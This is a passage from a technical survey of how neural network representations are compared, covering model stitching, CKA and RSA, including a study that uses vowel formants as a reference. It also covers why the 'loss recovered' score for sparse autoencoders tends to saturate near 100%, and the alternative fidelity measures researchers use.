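The linear map $M$ sends the center of the red cluster to an activation that the receiver classifies as 0, the center of the green cluster to one that it classifies as 1, and so on. If an input is offset from its cluster's center by $e$, $M$ sends it to $r_i + eM$, where $r_i$ is the activation to which $M$ sends the center. The receiver still assigns it the same digit as the center if $eM$ is small enough. This argument doesn't depend on what the clusters represent, so it works for all 3,628,800 ways of pairing ten clusters with ten digits.

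The argument is exact only where the joining layer can apply any linear map to the whole activation vector, as it can just before the final layer. Earlier in an image network, the joining layer has to apply the same map at every position, but it still has a lot of freedom because its output only needs to lead to the right answer.

Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined it with a layer trained on labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. When they cut at a later layer, the rejoined network learned the wrong labels as accurately as the original had learned the right ones. It was less accurate when they cut at an early layer, where different digits may not yet form separate clusters. Doubling the noise, which spread out the noise clusters, also lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0%. By comparison, the intact receiver scored 98% on real digits.

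Clustering also explains why an untrained sender is not a reliable control. Random layers can keep classes apart if the classes were already easy to separate. When Smith and colleagues fed color patches through an untrained network and stitched it to the gray-digit receiver, accuracy was 100% at every layer. Penalizing the joining layer's weights did not help either, because penalties strong enough to stop the color network from joining the digit network also stopped it from joining itself.

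Stitching does not always work, as the second row of the table shows. These experiments are consistent with the narrower interpretation in *KLAS* (2026) that a successful stitch shows the sender's representation contains enough information for the task. It does not show that the two networks use the same features of the input. That difference matters if one network has learned a shortcut, such as background color, that will fail on new data.

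### Training the joining layer on activations instead

In these experiments the joining layer learned from the task, so it was free to produce any activations that led to the right label. The alternative is direct matching, which trains it to reproduce the receiver's own activations for the same input. If $h(x)$ is the receiver's activation at the joint, direct matching minimizes the average of

$$\|s(f(x)) - h(x)\|.$$

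In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared the two methods on image networks. They took pairs of networks that differ only in their starting weights and repeated the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues had used for CKA. They also ran an easier test within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself.

| Score | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
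|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task training | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets (a common type of convolutional network) and 8.3% for the transformers. With task training, a given layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Saturation is probably part of the cause, since most pairs of layers, even distant ones, reached excellent accuracy when stitched. *Model Stitching* had already reported unexpectedly high accuracies for small ResNets in 2022.

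Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the receiver's normal activations from those that task training produced. The receiver gave correct answers to activations unlike any that real images produce in it. Direct matching gave high similarity only when the activations looked normal.

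Direct matching has the opposite weakness because it penalizes every mismatch equally, including those in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore. It can also miss mismatches that matter. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Mai, Zhang and colleagues stitched DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, a vision model trained on images with text. Direct matching left a tiny error at the joint, but the error grew as it passed through the receiver's frozen layers, especially when the joint was near the input.

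Training the joining layer only on the task can also make models look less compatible than they are. In an experiment on a satellite-image task, with the models joined after layer 2 of 24, this method reached 25.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 51.7% when the joining layer was first trained to reproduce the receiver's final activations and then trained on the task. A failed stitch may therefore result from poor training of the joining layer rather than from incompatible models.

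Mai and colleagues view stitching more favorably, and one of their results is hard to explain by clusters alone. They trained joining layers on 1.1 million general images without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to the stitched model's output for the satellite task. DINOv2 joined to SigLIP 2 scored 53.8%, compared with 53.5% for SigLIP 2 alone. The joining layer had never seen the satellite classes, so it could not have learned where to send each one. The stitched models also beat controls in which they inserted the same joining layer into a single model. They attribute this to the two models having complementary strengths. If they are right, the models can be joined partly because they encode different information.

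### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, keep stitching but change the images used to train the joining layer. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations at the joint nearly match those for the original image. They then train the joining layer to make the stitched network respond to these new images as the intact receiver does, and test the stitched network on ordinary images.

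To see why this helps, suppose the sender responds only to color. It produces the same activations for a 0 on a red background as for a plain red patch, but a receiver that uses shape produces different outputs for the two. The joining layer has to reproduce the receiver's output for the plain patch, so it cannot learn to map red to 0. If the two networks ignore the same features, this conflict does not arise and the stitch succeeds.

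The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 images, using one fixed receiver and several senders. One sender was trained on images with an added colored pixel that revealed the class. With ordinary stitching, this sender looked very similar to the receiver at deep layers, even with direct matching. With the new method, similarity quickly fell to chance. It fell less for a network first trained without labels, and even less for one that differed from the receiver only in its starting weights.

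In a second test, neither network had seen the colored pixels before. Ordinary joining layers still learned to exploit them, but the new method greatly reduced this and often nearly eliminated it.

In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity used stitching to argue that robust and non-robust networks are functionally similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the same with ordinary stitching on unaltered images, but the similarity dropped when they used the new training images. Pairs of robust networks remained the most similar.

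That last result also suggests a limitation. Two non-robust networks trained in the same way presumably rely on much the same cues, yet they scored lower than two robust ones. Non-robust networks tend to differ in which strange images they treat as equivalent, so a low score may partly reflect how they respond to images they would never be given in practice. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that functional similarity has no ground truth, and they tested only image classifiers.

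### Sufficient but not necessary

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, explain why stitching cannot distinguish the color network from the digit network. They call two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ functionally similar for a task $Y$ if neither adds anything about $Y$ once the other is known:

$$I(Y; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = 0,$$

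where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input $X$ in place of $Y$. Since the input determines the correct label, two representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the label. Representational similarity is therefore sufficient for functional similarity.

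Two representations can be functionally similar without encoding the same information. In a dataset of colored digits where color and digit always agree, a representation of color alone and a representation of shape alone both determine the label, so they are functionally similar. But the first contains the exact shade of the background, while the second contains the style of the handwriting.

A real joining layer cannot extract all the information in a representation, so Almudévar and Ortega count only the information that a chosen family of joining layers can use. Under this definition, the increase in loss after stitching measures how much usable information about the task is in the receiver's representation but missing from the sender's. Stitching one way tests only for information missing from the sender, so they recommend stitching both ways and reporting the lower score.

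They tested the theory on 12,459 pairs of layers from image networks, measuring representational similarity as the share of variance in one layer that a map from the other could explain. Pairs with a share close to 1 almost always had high functional similarity, but so did many pairs with low representational similarity. The guarantee is exact only for a perfect match. If a map explains 99% of the variance, the remaining 1% could still contain information that a task needs. The same problem can occur with a near-perfect CKA score.

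The theory also suggests making stitching stricter by using a more detailed task. If two representations are functionally similar for a task, they are also similar for any coarser version of it, provided the joining layers and classifiers are flexible enough. Almudévar and Ortega tested this on CIFAR-100, which sorts images into 100 classes and also into 20 broader groups. Similarity was higher for the 20 groups than for the 100 classes, with rare exceptions among pairs that scored near the maximum on both.

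## The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of metric

To compare activations, researchers first have to choose a set of inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski argue that researchers have spent a decade debating which score to use while mostly ignoring the choice of inputs, which can change the result more. To show that a choice of inputs makes a score wrong, and not just different, researchers need to know what the score should have been. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore studied vowels, because phoneticians can measure how vowels are arranged without using any of the models being compared.

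### Vowels as an outside reference

Vowels differ mainly in the resonances of the vocal tract, called formants. The first formant depends on the height of the tongue, and the second on how far forward it is. In a typical male voice, the first two formants are near 240 and 2,400 hertz for the vowel in "see", and near 250 and 595 hertz for the vowel in "too". Each vowel can be plotted as a point using these two frequencies, so we can measure the distance between any two vowels.

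The study used recordings in 15 languages, with between 5 and 28 vowel categories each. For every category, Khaous and Wisniewski took the median formants of all its instances as the reference position, and averaged a model's activations over the same instances to get one vector. RSA then compared the distances between reference positions with the distances between vectors, by rank. Two halves of the recordings gave almost the same reference distances, but this check would not reveal a consistent error in the formant software, because the error would affect both halves.

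They scored 27 representations this way, including nine untrained networks and an image model that received pictures of the sound:

| Representation | Median RSA score over 15 languages |
|---|---|
| The reference compared with itself | 1.00 |
| Pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Spectral features, computed without learning | 0.85 |
| Neural codecs (networks that compress sound) | 0.84 |
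| Four raw formants | 0.76 |
| Untrained networks | 0.50 |
| Image model | 0.33 |

The pre-trained models beat the spectral features by 0.047, which is 9.4% of the distance between the untrained networks' score and a perfect match. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that 46% of this lead is an artifact of scoring each model at its best layer, when the spectral features have only one layer.

The raw formants score only 0.76 even though they include the two measurements that define the reference, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that information is missing. The score is probably low because the list adds two more formants and because RSA used cosine to compare the lists but ordinary distance for the reference.

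### Which vowels, and how many

This dataset has 28 vowel categories for English, enough to try many selections. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random selections of these categories at each size. For each selection, they computed the gap between the scores of HuBERT-large, a pre-trained speech model, and a standard set of spectral features.

| English vowels compared | Average gap | Standard deviation across selections |
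|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 (all) | 0.059 | – |

Two researchers who each picked five vowels at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, although the gap they are trying to measure is only 0.0545. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of these selections would put the spectral features ahead. Changing the number of vowels changed the average gap by only 0.005.

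Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that the number of categories has no measurable effect. That is true of the average, but the last column shows that a single study with few categories is much less reliable. Part of the improvement with more categories comes from overlap, because any two selections of 20 vowels out of 28 share at least 12.

Researchers do not pick vowels at random. But even when Khaous and Wisniewski kept only selections about as spread out as the vowels of a real language, the standard deviation for five vowels fell from 0.144 to 0.113, which was still twice the average gap. Four statistics of how well the chosen vowels covered the formant plane explained only 10% of the variation in the gap, so a reader needs the full list of categories to judge a result.

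### Why invariance does not help

The debate about scores has mostly been about invariance, which concerns the columns of the activation matrix $X$. Choosing and grouping inputs changes its rows. Let $P$ be a matrix that selects some inputs and averages them into categories, so that the comparison uses $PX$ in place of $X$. For any rotation $Q$ of the units,

$$(PXQ)(PXQ)^\top = PXX^\top P^\top,$$

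so CKA is invariant to rotation whatever $P$ is. But this says nothing about how the score for one choice of $P$ relates to the score for another. Khaous and Wisniewski make the same point in words: an invariance describes what a score does with a matrix of comparisons among inputs, and researchers choose the inputs before that matrix exists.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) illustrates this with a small model of four units that respond to an input direction and have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle gives a second network that is equally good at any task that treats all directions alike.

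Suppose the second network's preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees. With inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, CKA between the two networks is 0.82, because each input matches one unit's preferred direction in the first network but falls halfway between two in the second. For the same two networks with inputs at 22.5, 112.5, 202.5 and 292.5 degrees, CKA is exactly 1, because every input is 22.5 degrees from the nearest preferred direction in both.

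### Equal and unequal shifts

Changing the inputs can change every model's score without changing how the models compare. If the new inputs change model $a$'s score by $\delta_a$ and model $b$'s by $\delta_b$, the gap between them changes by $\delta_a - \delta_b$. A shift that all models share cancels out, so only differences between the shifts can change which model looks better and by how much.

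When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12 broader categories, every score rose, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. Some of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 0.9 has little room to improve. Still, the lead of a strong pre-trained model over its untrained versions shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. Both sets of categories are defensible, because linguists disagree about how finely to divide English vowels.

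Discarding inputs can have the same effect. Researchers often drop very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. Polish was the only language in which the spectral features beat the pre-trained model, and their lead ranged from 0.002 to 0.047 depending on the minimum vowel length.

Khaous and Wisniewski could not predict such distortions just by checking which vowels the filter removed. Across all 15 languages, the filter's bias toward certain vowels barely correlated with its effect on the comparison (correlation 0.12). They had expected the largest effect in Russian, where unstressed vowels are strongly reduced. The filter did remove the most from Russian, but relative scores changed more in three other languages. The only reliable check was to repeat the comparison with different thresholds.

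### Rankings of models and rankings of languages

RSA, CKA and Procrustes largely agreed in this study, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between their orderings of the 27 representations. The pre-trained models led by 9.4% with RSA, 8.7% with CKA and 6.7% with Procrustes, each measured on that score's own anchored scale. Much of the agreement comes from how easy it is to tell trained models from untrained ones. Without the untrained networks and the image model, the correlations dropped to 0.78 to 0.91.

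The orderings also mostly survived a change of vowels. The table compares this with a change of score, for the 16 remaining representations in English:

| Change | Rank correlation between the two orderings |
|---|---|
| Different selection of 20 vowels | 0.92 |
| Different selection of 14 vowels | 0.84 |
| Procrustes in place of RSA | 0.64 |
| Different selection of 5 vowels | 0.31 |

This table supports a narrower claim than the title of Khaous and Wisniewski's paper, "A Better Metric Will Not Save You". With 14 vowels, the median for their languages, the selection of vowels changes the size of the gap considerably, but the choice of score affects the order of the models more than the selection does. The selection matters more for the order only when there are few categories, as in Spanish, which has five vowels.

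Rankings of languages were much less stable. Khaous and Wisniewski ranked the 15 languages by how far a pre-trained model beat the spectral features. Changing the minimum vowel length produced a ranking that correlated only 0.51 with the original, and changing how RSA measures distance produced one that correlated 0.52. With so few languages, these figures are imprecise, and the 0.51 is compatible with no correlation.

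A likely reason for the difference is that models compared within one language are all tested on the same vowels and recordings, so much of any shift is common to them and cancels out in the comparison. But each language has its own vowels, and a filter removes different ones from each. Khaous and Wisniewski warn that this weakens claims that a multilingual model represents some languages as well as others.

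### Dogs and mixed categories

Re-Align (2026), a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, held a contest to find 1,000 images on which a large collection of vision models would have the lowest average CKA. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, brought average CKA across about 141 models down to 0.45 using only images of dogs and a few wild relatives, although one might expect strange or varied images to work best.

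The activations can be written as $X = M + W$, where $M$ holds the average for each image's category and $W$ holds the differences within categories. When the images include dogs, cars and furniture, $M$ accounts for much of the variance and is similar across all competent classifiers. If all the images belong to the same category, every row of $M$ is the same, so centering removes it and CKA depends only on $W$.

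The formula that splits CKA into directions shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ten categories account for half the variance, spread evenly over nine directions, and differences within categories spread the other half over 100 directions. Suppose also that two networks agree perfectly about the categories and not at all within them. With many images, CKA is about

$$\frac{9\,(0.5/9)^2}{9\,(0.5/9)^2 + 100\,(0.5/100)^2} \approx 0.92.$$

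With images from a single category, the same networks would score no better than chance. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern between image and text models.

The contest result is weaker evidence than this calculation. The team used an optimizer to pick the 1,000 most divisive images out of 6,250, so the restriction to dogs does not fully explain the low score. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a workshop paper about the entry, says the restriction removes the categorical signal entirely, but the images covered 118 breeds that ImageNet classifiers learn to tell apart. Re-Align accepted the contest reports after only a light review.

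A second track asked for the 20 models with the highest average CKA on hidden images. One team tried four sets of models and, in Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, reported how each did on two public datasets as well:

| Set of 20 models | Imagenette (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Hidden images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed designs, chosen for high CKA on Imagenette | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
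| Attention-based, chosen by optimizer | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Vision transformers, chosen by hand | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Mostly convolutional | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The set that ranked first on Imagenette ranked last on the hidden images. Some drop was to be expected because the team had picked that set for its Imagenette score, and the differences in the last column are small. But changing the images lowered the mixed set's score by 0.28 and the hand-picked transformers' score by only 0.06.

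Inputs can make even meaningless networks look alike. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, separately added heavy random noise to the weights of two copies of a trained network and compared the copies' first layers on 20 images. CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. Images with similar pixels had similar activations in both noisy networks, and the small sample may also have raised the score.

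To correct for this, they compute the matrix of inner products for the raw pixels, $K^0$, and subtract the multiple of it that best fits each network's matrix $K$. CKA on what remained was 0.43 for the noisy pair and 0.72 for the related pair. This correction suits researchers who care only about what a network adds to its input. The vowel study aims to recover an arrangement already present in the sound, so the correction could remove part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

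### How far the vowel result generalizes

Khaous and Wisniewski point out two limits of the figures for selecting and merging vowels. The figures come from English alone, the only language in the study with enough categories, and they concern categories that are each averaged over many recordings. Most work on CKA instead gives every input its own row, so researchers choose which inputs to include but do not group them. Khaous and Wisniewski tested only their result about layers outside speech. On computer-generated images of simple shapes, raw pixels beat two of three trained vision models when each model used its best layer, and all three when every model used the same relative depth.

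*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) gives better evidence about inputs. It computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and tested whether model pairs that were similar on one dataset were also similar on another. The correlation averaged 0.756, so similarity on one dataset predicts similarity on another fairly well but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Pairs with mid-range similarity varied the most. Medical images and photographs of aircraft gave results unlike those from almost any other dataset. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn without labels, were the most consistent across datasets.

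The relationship between similarity and performance also depended on the dataset. On datasets with a narrow subject, such as flowers, two models that both did well usually had similar representations, but on ImageNet, many pairs did well with quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that whether good models converge on similar representations depends on the images used to compare them.

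Less is known about language models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computes CKA separately on four collections of text, covering general language, two kinds of mathematics and truthfulness. One collection may not be enough because, as Yamins and Nayebi explain, a CKA score applies only to the inputs sampled, unless those inputs are sufficient to determine the whole task. If fine-tuning changed how a model handles one rare kind of request, CKA computed on ordinary text could miss the change completely.

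## Why "loss recovered" stays near 100% for sparse autoencoders

CKA and stitching compare one network with another. Alignment researchers also need to know how well an explanation matches the network it explains. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a standard score is "loss recovered", which measures how well a language model still predicts text when an SAE's output replaces the activations at one layer. SAEs that do quite different amounts of damage often all score close to the maximum, because the score's baseline is a model with that layer wiped out.

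### How an SAE rebuilds activations

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE describes each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step, the encoder, computes a value for every latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these values to zero, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each active latent's direction by its value and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ while keeping the number of active latents small. For example, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 latents for a 768-unit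 layer of GPT-2, with about 32 latents active for each token.

The simplest fidelity score for an SAE is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of squared reconstruction error to the activations' total variance. Researchers can compute it without running the rest of the model. Like CKA, however, it gives little weight to directions in which activations barely vary, so an SAE that omits a direction with 1% of the variance loses only one percentage point.

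### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Loss recovered tests whether the errors matter to the model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the procedure, which runs the model three times on the same text:

1. Run the intact model and record its loss, $H_{\text{orig}}$.
2. Replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, let the later layers continue as usual, and record the loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$.
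3. Replace the same activations with zeros and record the loss, $H_{\text{zero}}$.

The loss here is cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 2.30 to 10%. The score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{orig}}}.$$

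Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00, and zeroing the layer raises it to 12.00. One SAE gives a loss of 2.10 and scores (12.00 − 2.10)/(12.00 − 2.00), or 99%. Another gives 2.30 and scores 97%. The scores differ by only two percentage points, although the second SAE adds three times as much loss.

To see why, write $\Delta = H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{orig}}$ for the loss that the SAE adds and $B = H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{orig}}$ for the loss that zeroing adds. Then

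$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{B}.$$

For any fixed $\Delta$, the score approaches 100% as $B$ grows. The gap between two SAEs is $(\Delta_2 - \Delta_1)/B$, so it shrinks toward zero as well. The same two SAEs therefore get very different scores with different baselines:

| Loss with the layer ablated | SAE with a loss of 2.10 | SAE with a loss of 2.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 90% | 70% |
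| 5.00 | 97% | 90% |
| 12.00 | 99% | 97% |
| 22.00 | 99.5% | 98.5% |

Zeroing is an especially harsh baseline for the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from each layer of a transformer to the next. Setting it to zero at every position erases all information about the input text, so the later layers can only make the same prediction everywhere. A loss of 12.00 is worse than the 10.8 that comes from assigning equal probability to 50,000 tokens, so an SAE can easily improve on it.

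Scores near 100% still rank SAEs for the same layer correctly, because $B$ is the same for all of them. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using different amounts of data. In one setting, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.993, and the one trained on 500 million scored 0.995. These scores fall short of 1 by 0.007 and 0.005, so the first SAE adds about 1.4 times as much loss as the second. Because the scores are rounded to three decimals, the true factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7.

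Loss recovered can also rank SAEs from different layers in the wrong order. If zeroing the activations adds 10 to the loss at one layer and 3 at another, an SAE that adds 0.30 at the first layer scores 97%, while an SAE that adds half as much, 0.15, at the second scores only 95%.

Averaging over tokens can also hide failures on rare behaviors that matter for safety work. Suppose an SAE leaves out the information behind a rare behavior, and this omission raises the loss by 5 on one token in a thousand but doesn't change it on the others. The average loss rises by 0.005. If the baseline's loss is 10 higher than the intact model's, loss recovered is still 99.95%.

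### Loss restated as training compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that even a poor account of a model's behavior can score highly against zero ablation. They proposed measuring how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though the SAE's loss recovered was 98.2%.

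The two figures can both be right because language models need a lot of extra compute to lower their loss a little. If, for illustration, each tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by 12%, a loss of 2.00 becomes 2.24 with a tenth of the compute. That would count as 97.6% recovered against a baseline of 12.00. On the same assumption, the SAEs that scored 99% and 97% above give the same loss as models trained with 37% and 6% of the compute.

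This measure avoids the saturation because it doesn't use an ablation baseline. But it requires a curve that relates loss to compute, which researchers get by training a series of similar models. Companies that build such models have the data, but outside researchers often don't. A large model with a damaged layer may also fail on different text than a smaller intact model with the same loss. The GPT-4 result is now mainly of historical interest, and later work has generally used simpler measures.

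### How work of 2025 and 2026 reports fidelity

Researchers still use loss recovered against zero ablation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses it as the main check of how an SAE affects the model, and it is one of the scores in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) calls the curve relating fidelity to sparsity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

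An SAE can achieve the best possible fidelity and sparsity and still explain nothing. For example, an SAE with a separate latent for every activation vector it will ever receive would reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active latent, but it would only be a lookup table.

Karvonen and colleagues also found the problem in real SAEs when they trained more than 200, of seven types, and compared them on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs, whose dictionaries contain smaller dictionaries that must also reconstruct the activations on their own, had slightly lower fidelity than other types at the same sparsity. But in the usual range of sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures, including tests of whether separate concepts have separate latents.

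Some researchers now report the increase in loss, $\Delta$, without normalizing it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, used it to measure the benefit of a short extra training stage that makes an SAE preserve the model's outputs as well as its activations. This stage cut the added loss by 20% to 50%. If an SAE adds 0.10 to the loss and the baseline adds 10, such a cut would raise loss recovered only from 99.0% to between 99.2% and 99.5%. The extra training improved some other SAEBench measures and worsened others.

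*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, measures fidelity mainly by the raw increase in loss and the share of variance left unexplained. It also says that researchers have no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. The unexplained share was roughly the same everywhere in the model, but SAEs on the residual stream consistently added more loss than SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks that write to it. One likely reason is that an error in one block's output affects only that block's contribution, while an error in the residual stream affects everything the model has computed so far.

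He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, also found a mismatch between explained variance and added loss in SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Doubling the target number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but generally reduced the added loss. In their smallest model, SAEs on the residual stream preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, much worse in the next few, and better again in deeper layers, although explained variance remained substantial throughout. SAEs on attention outputs did worst, unlike in Google's results. The two teams studied different models, and Google's team read attention activations before the block's final linear step, while Alibaba's read them after it.

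Another alternative is KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities that the intact model gives to possible next tokens with the probabilities it gives after the SAE is inserted:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

KL divergence detects changes that cancel out in the average loss. Suppose only two next words are possible at each of two positions in a text, and the intact model gives each word a 50% probability. With the SAE inserted, the model gives the correct word 80% at one position and 31.25% at the other. The average loss stays the same, because 0.8 × 0.3125 equals 0.5 × 0.5. The KL divergence averages about 0.15, because the predictions have changed at both positions.

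A score based on KL divergence can also saturate if researchers express it as a ratio. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives SAEBench's formula, which is 1 minus the ratio of the KL divergence with the SAE to the KL divergence with zeros in place of the activations. An extremely bad baseline pushes this score toward 1, as it does loss recovered.

A milder baseline than zeros reduces the problem. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces activations with their average over a batch of text, on the grounds that zeros exaggerate the effect of the ablation by giving later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. The average still contains what activations have in common, so an SAE has to reconstruct what is specific to each token to score well.

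A high loss-recovered score also doesn't show that an SAE has learned a stable set of latents. Ghosh and colleagues matched each latent in SAEs trained on less data to one in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They called a match strict if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7. For SAEs trained on 5 million tokens, 28% of latents had a strict match in one design and 2% in another. With 50 million tokens, the figures rose to 47% and 29%. Too little data may not fully explain the mismatches, because earlier work they cite found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different latents.

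### Equal error and equal sparsity, but different readouts

Deshpande proved that squared error and sparsity together do not determine what someone can read from a reconstruction. The proof uses a readout like the one Harvey and colleagues used to interpret CKA, which is a linear prediction of some target fitted with a penalty on large weights. It needs only two inputs and two units. In this version, the penalty is 0.5:

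| | Activations for input 1 | Activations for input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Reconstruction A | 1.5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Reconstruction B | 1, 0 | 0, 1.5 |

Each reconstruction uses one latent per input, and each has a total squared error of $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Now fit a readout that should give 1 for input 1 and 0 for input 2. When input 1's activation has size $t$, the best readout gives it the value

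$$\frac{t^2}{t^2 + 1}.$$

This is 0.50 for the original, 0.69 for reconstruction A and 0.50 for reconstruction B, so B preserves this readout exactly and A distorts it. A preserves a readout that should pick out input 2, and B distorts that one by the same amount. The average distortion over all possible targets is also the same for A and B. The general proof holds for any positive size in place of 1, any positive error in place of 0.5, and any positive penalty.

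The distortion in this example is mild, since a simple threshold could still separate the two inputs. But equal error can also hide the complete loss of a feature. If two features contribute equally to the variance and are active equally often, leaving out either one can produce the same error and sparsity. An auditor would care which one was left out if one tracked whether a statement was true and the other tracked punctuation.

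To test whether training could exploit this freedom, Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2. One SAE in each pair was also trained to preserve readouts. The reconstruction errors within each pair differed by at most 0.31%, but the added training goal reduced the average distortion of readouts by 10.6% to 11.4%. The SAE with this goal did clearly better on 67% to 69% of randomly chosen targets, and the ordinary one did better on 9% to 10%.

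Preserving readouts did not always preserve behavior. On ordinary web text, GPT-2's predictions were slightly closer to the original model's, by KL divergence, with the new SAEs inserted than with the ordinary ones. But on a test of identifying which of two people a sentence refers to, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs. One explanation is that the readouts are refitted to each reconstruction, while GPT-2's later layers have fixed weights and cannot adapt to changed activations. The experiment covers one layer of a small, old model, so the effects may differ in size in other layers and models.

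Reconstruction error is still informative in many comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that when they changed only the size of an SAE and kept its sparsity fixed, squared error closely tracked the added loss and the KL divergence. The relationship was weaker across SAE designs, because those that keep only the $k$ largest latents added less loss than other types at the same squared error.

### The case for ratios

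Raw losses are hard to interpret on their own, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged when they criticized loss recovered. Suppose that zeroing the output of one MLP block raises a model's loss by only 0.12. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.10 at the same point is barely better than deleting the block's output, even though it looks excellent by raw loss. Its loss recovered is only 17%, which makes the problem clear.

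Ratios also let researchers compare layers and models whose activations differ in scale. McDougall and colleagues note that typical activation size can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and locations. They divide the squared error by the variance because the same error could be negligible in one place and severe in another.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on different tasks. Some reconstruct the average activation of a passage, while others predict the average activation of a neighboring passage, which is much harder. To adjust for this difference in difficulty, the paper divides each SAE's explained variance by that of a reference model with the same inputs and targets. For example, if an SAE explains 30% of the variance in the neighboring passage and a predictor without the sparsity limit explains 33%, the SAE scores 0.91. The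 reference model has to be good, because a weak one would make every SAE look better.

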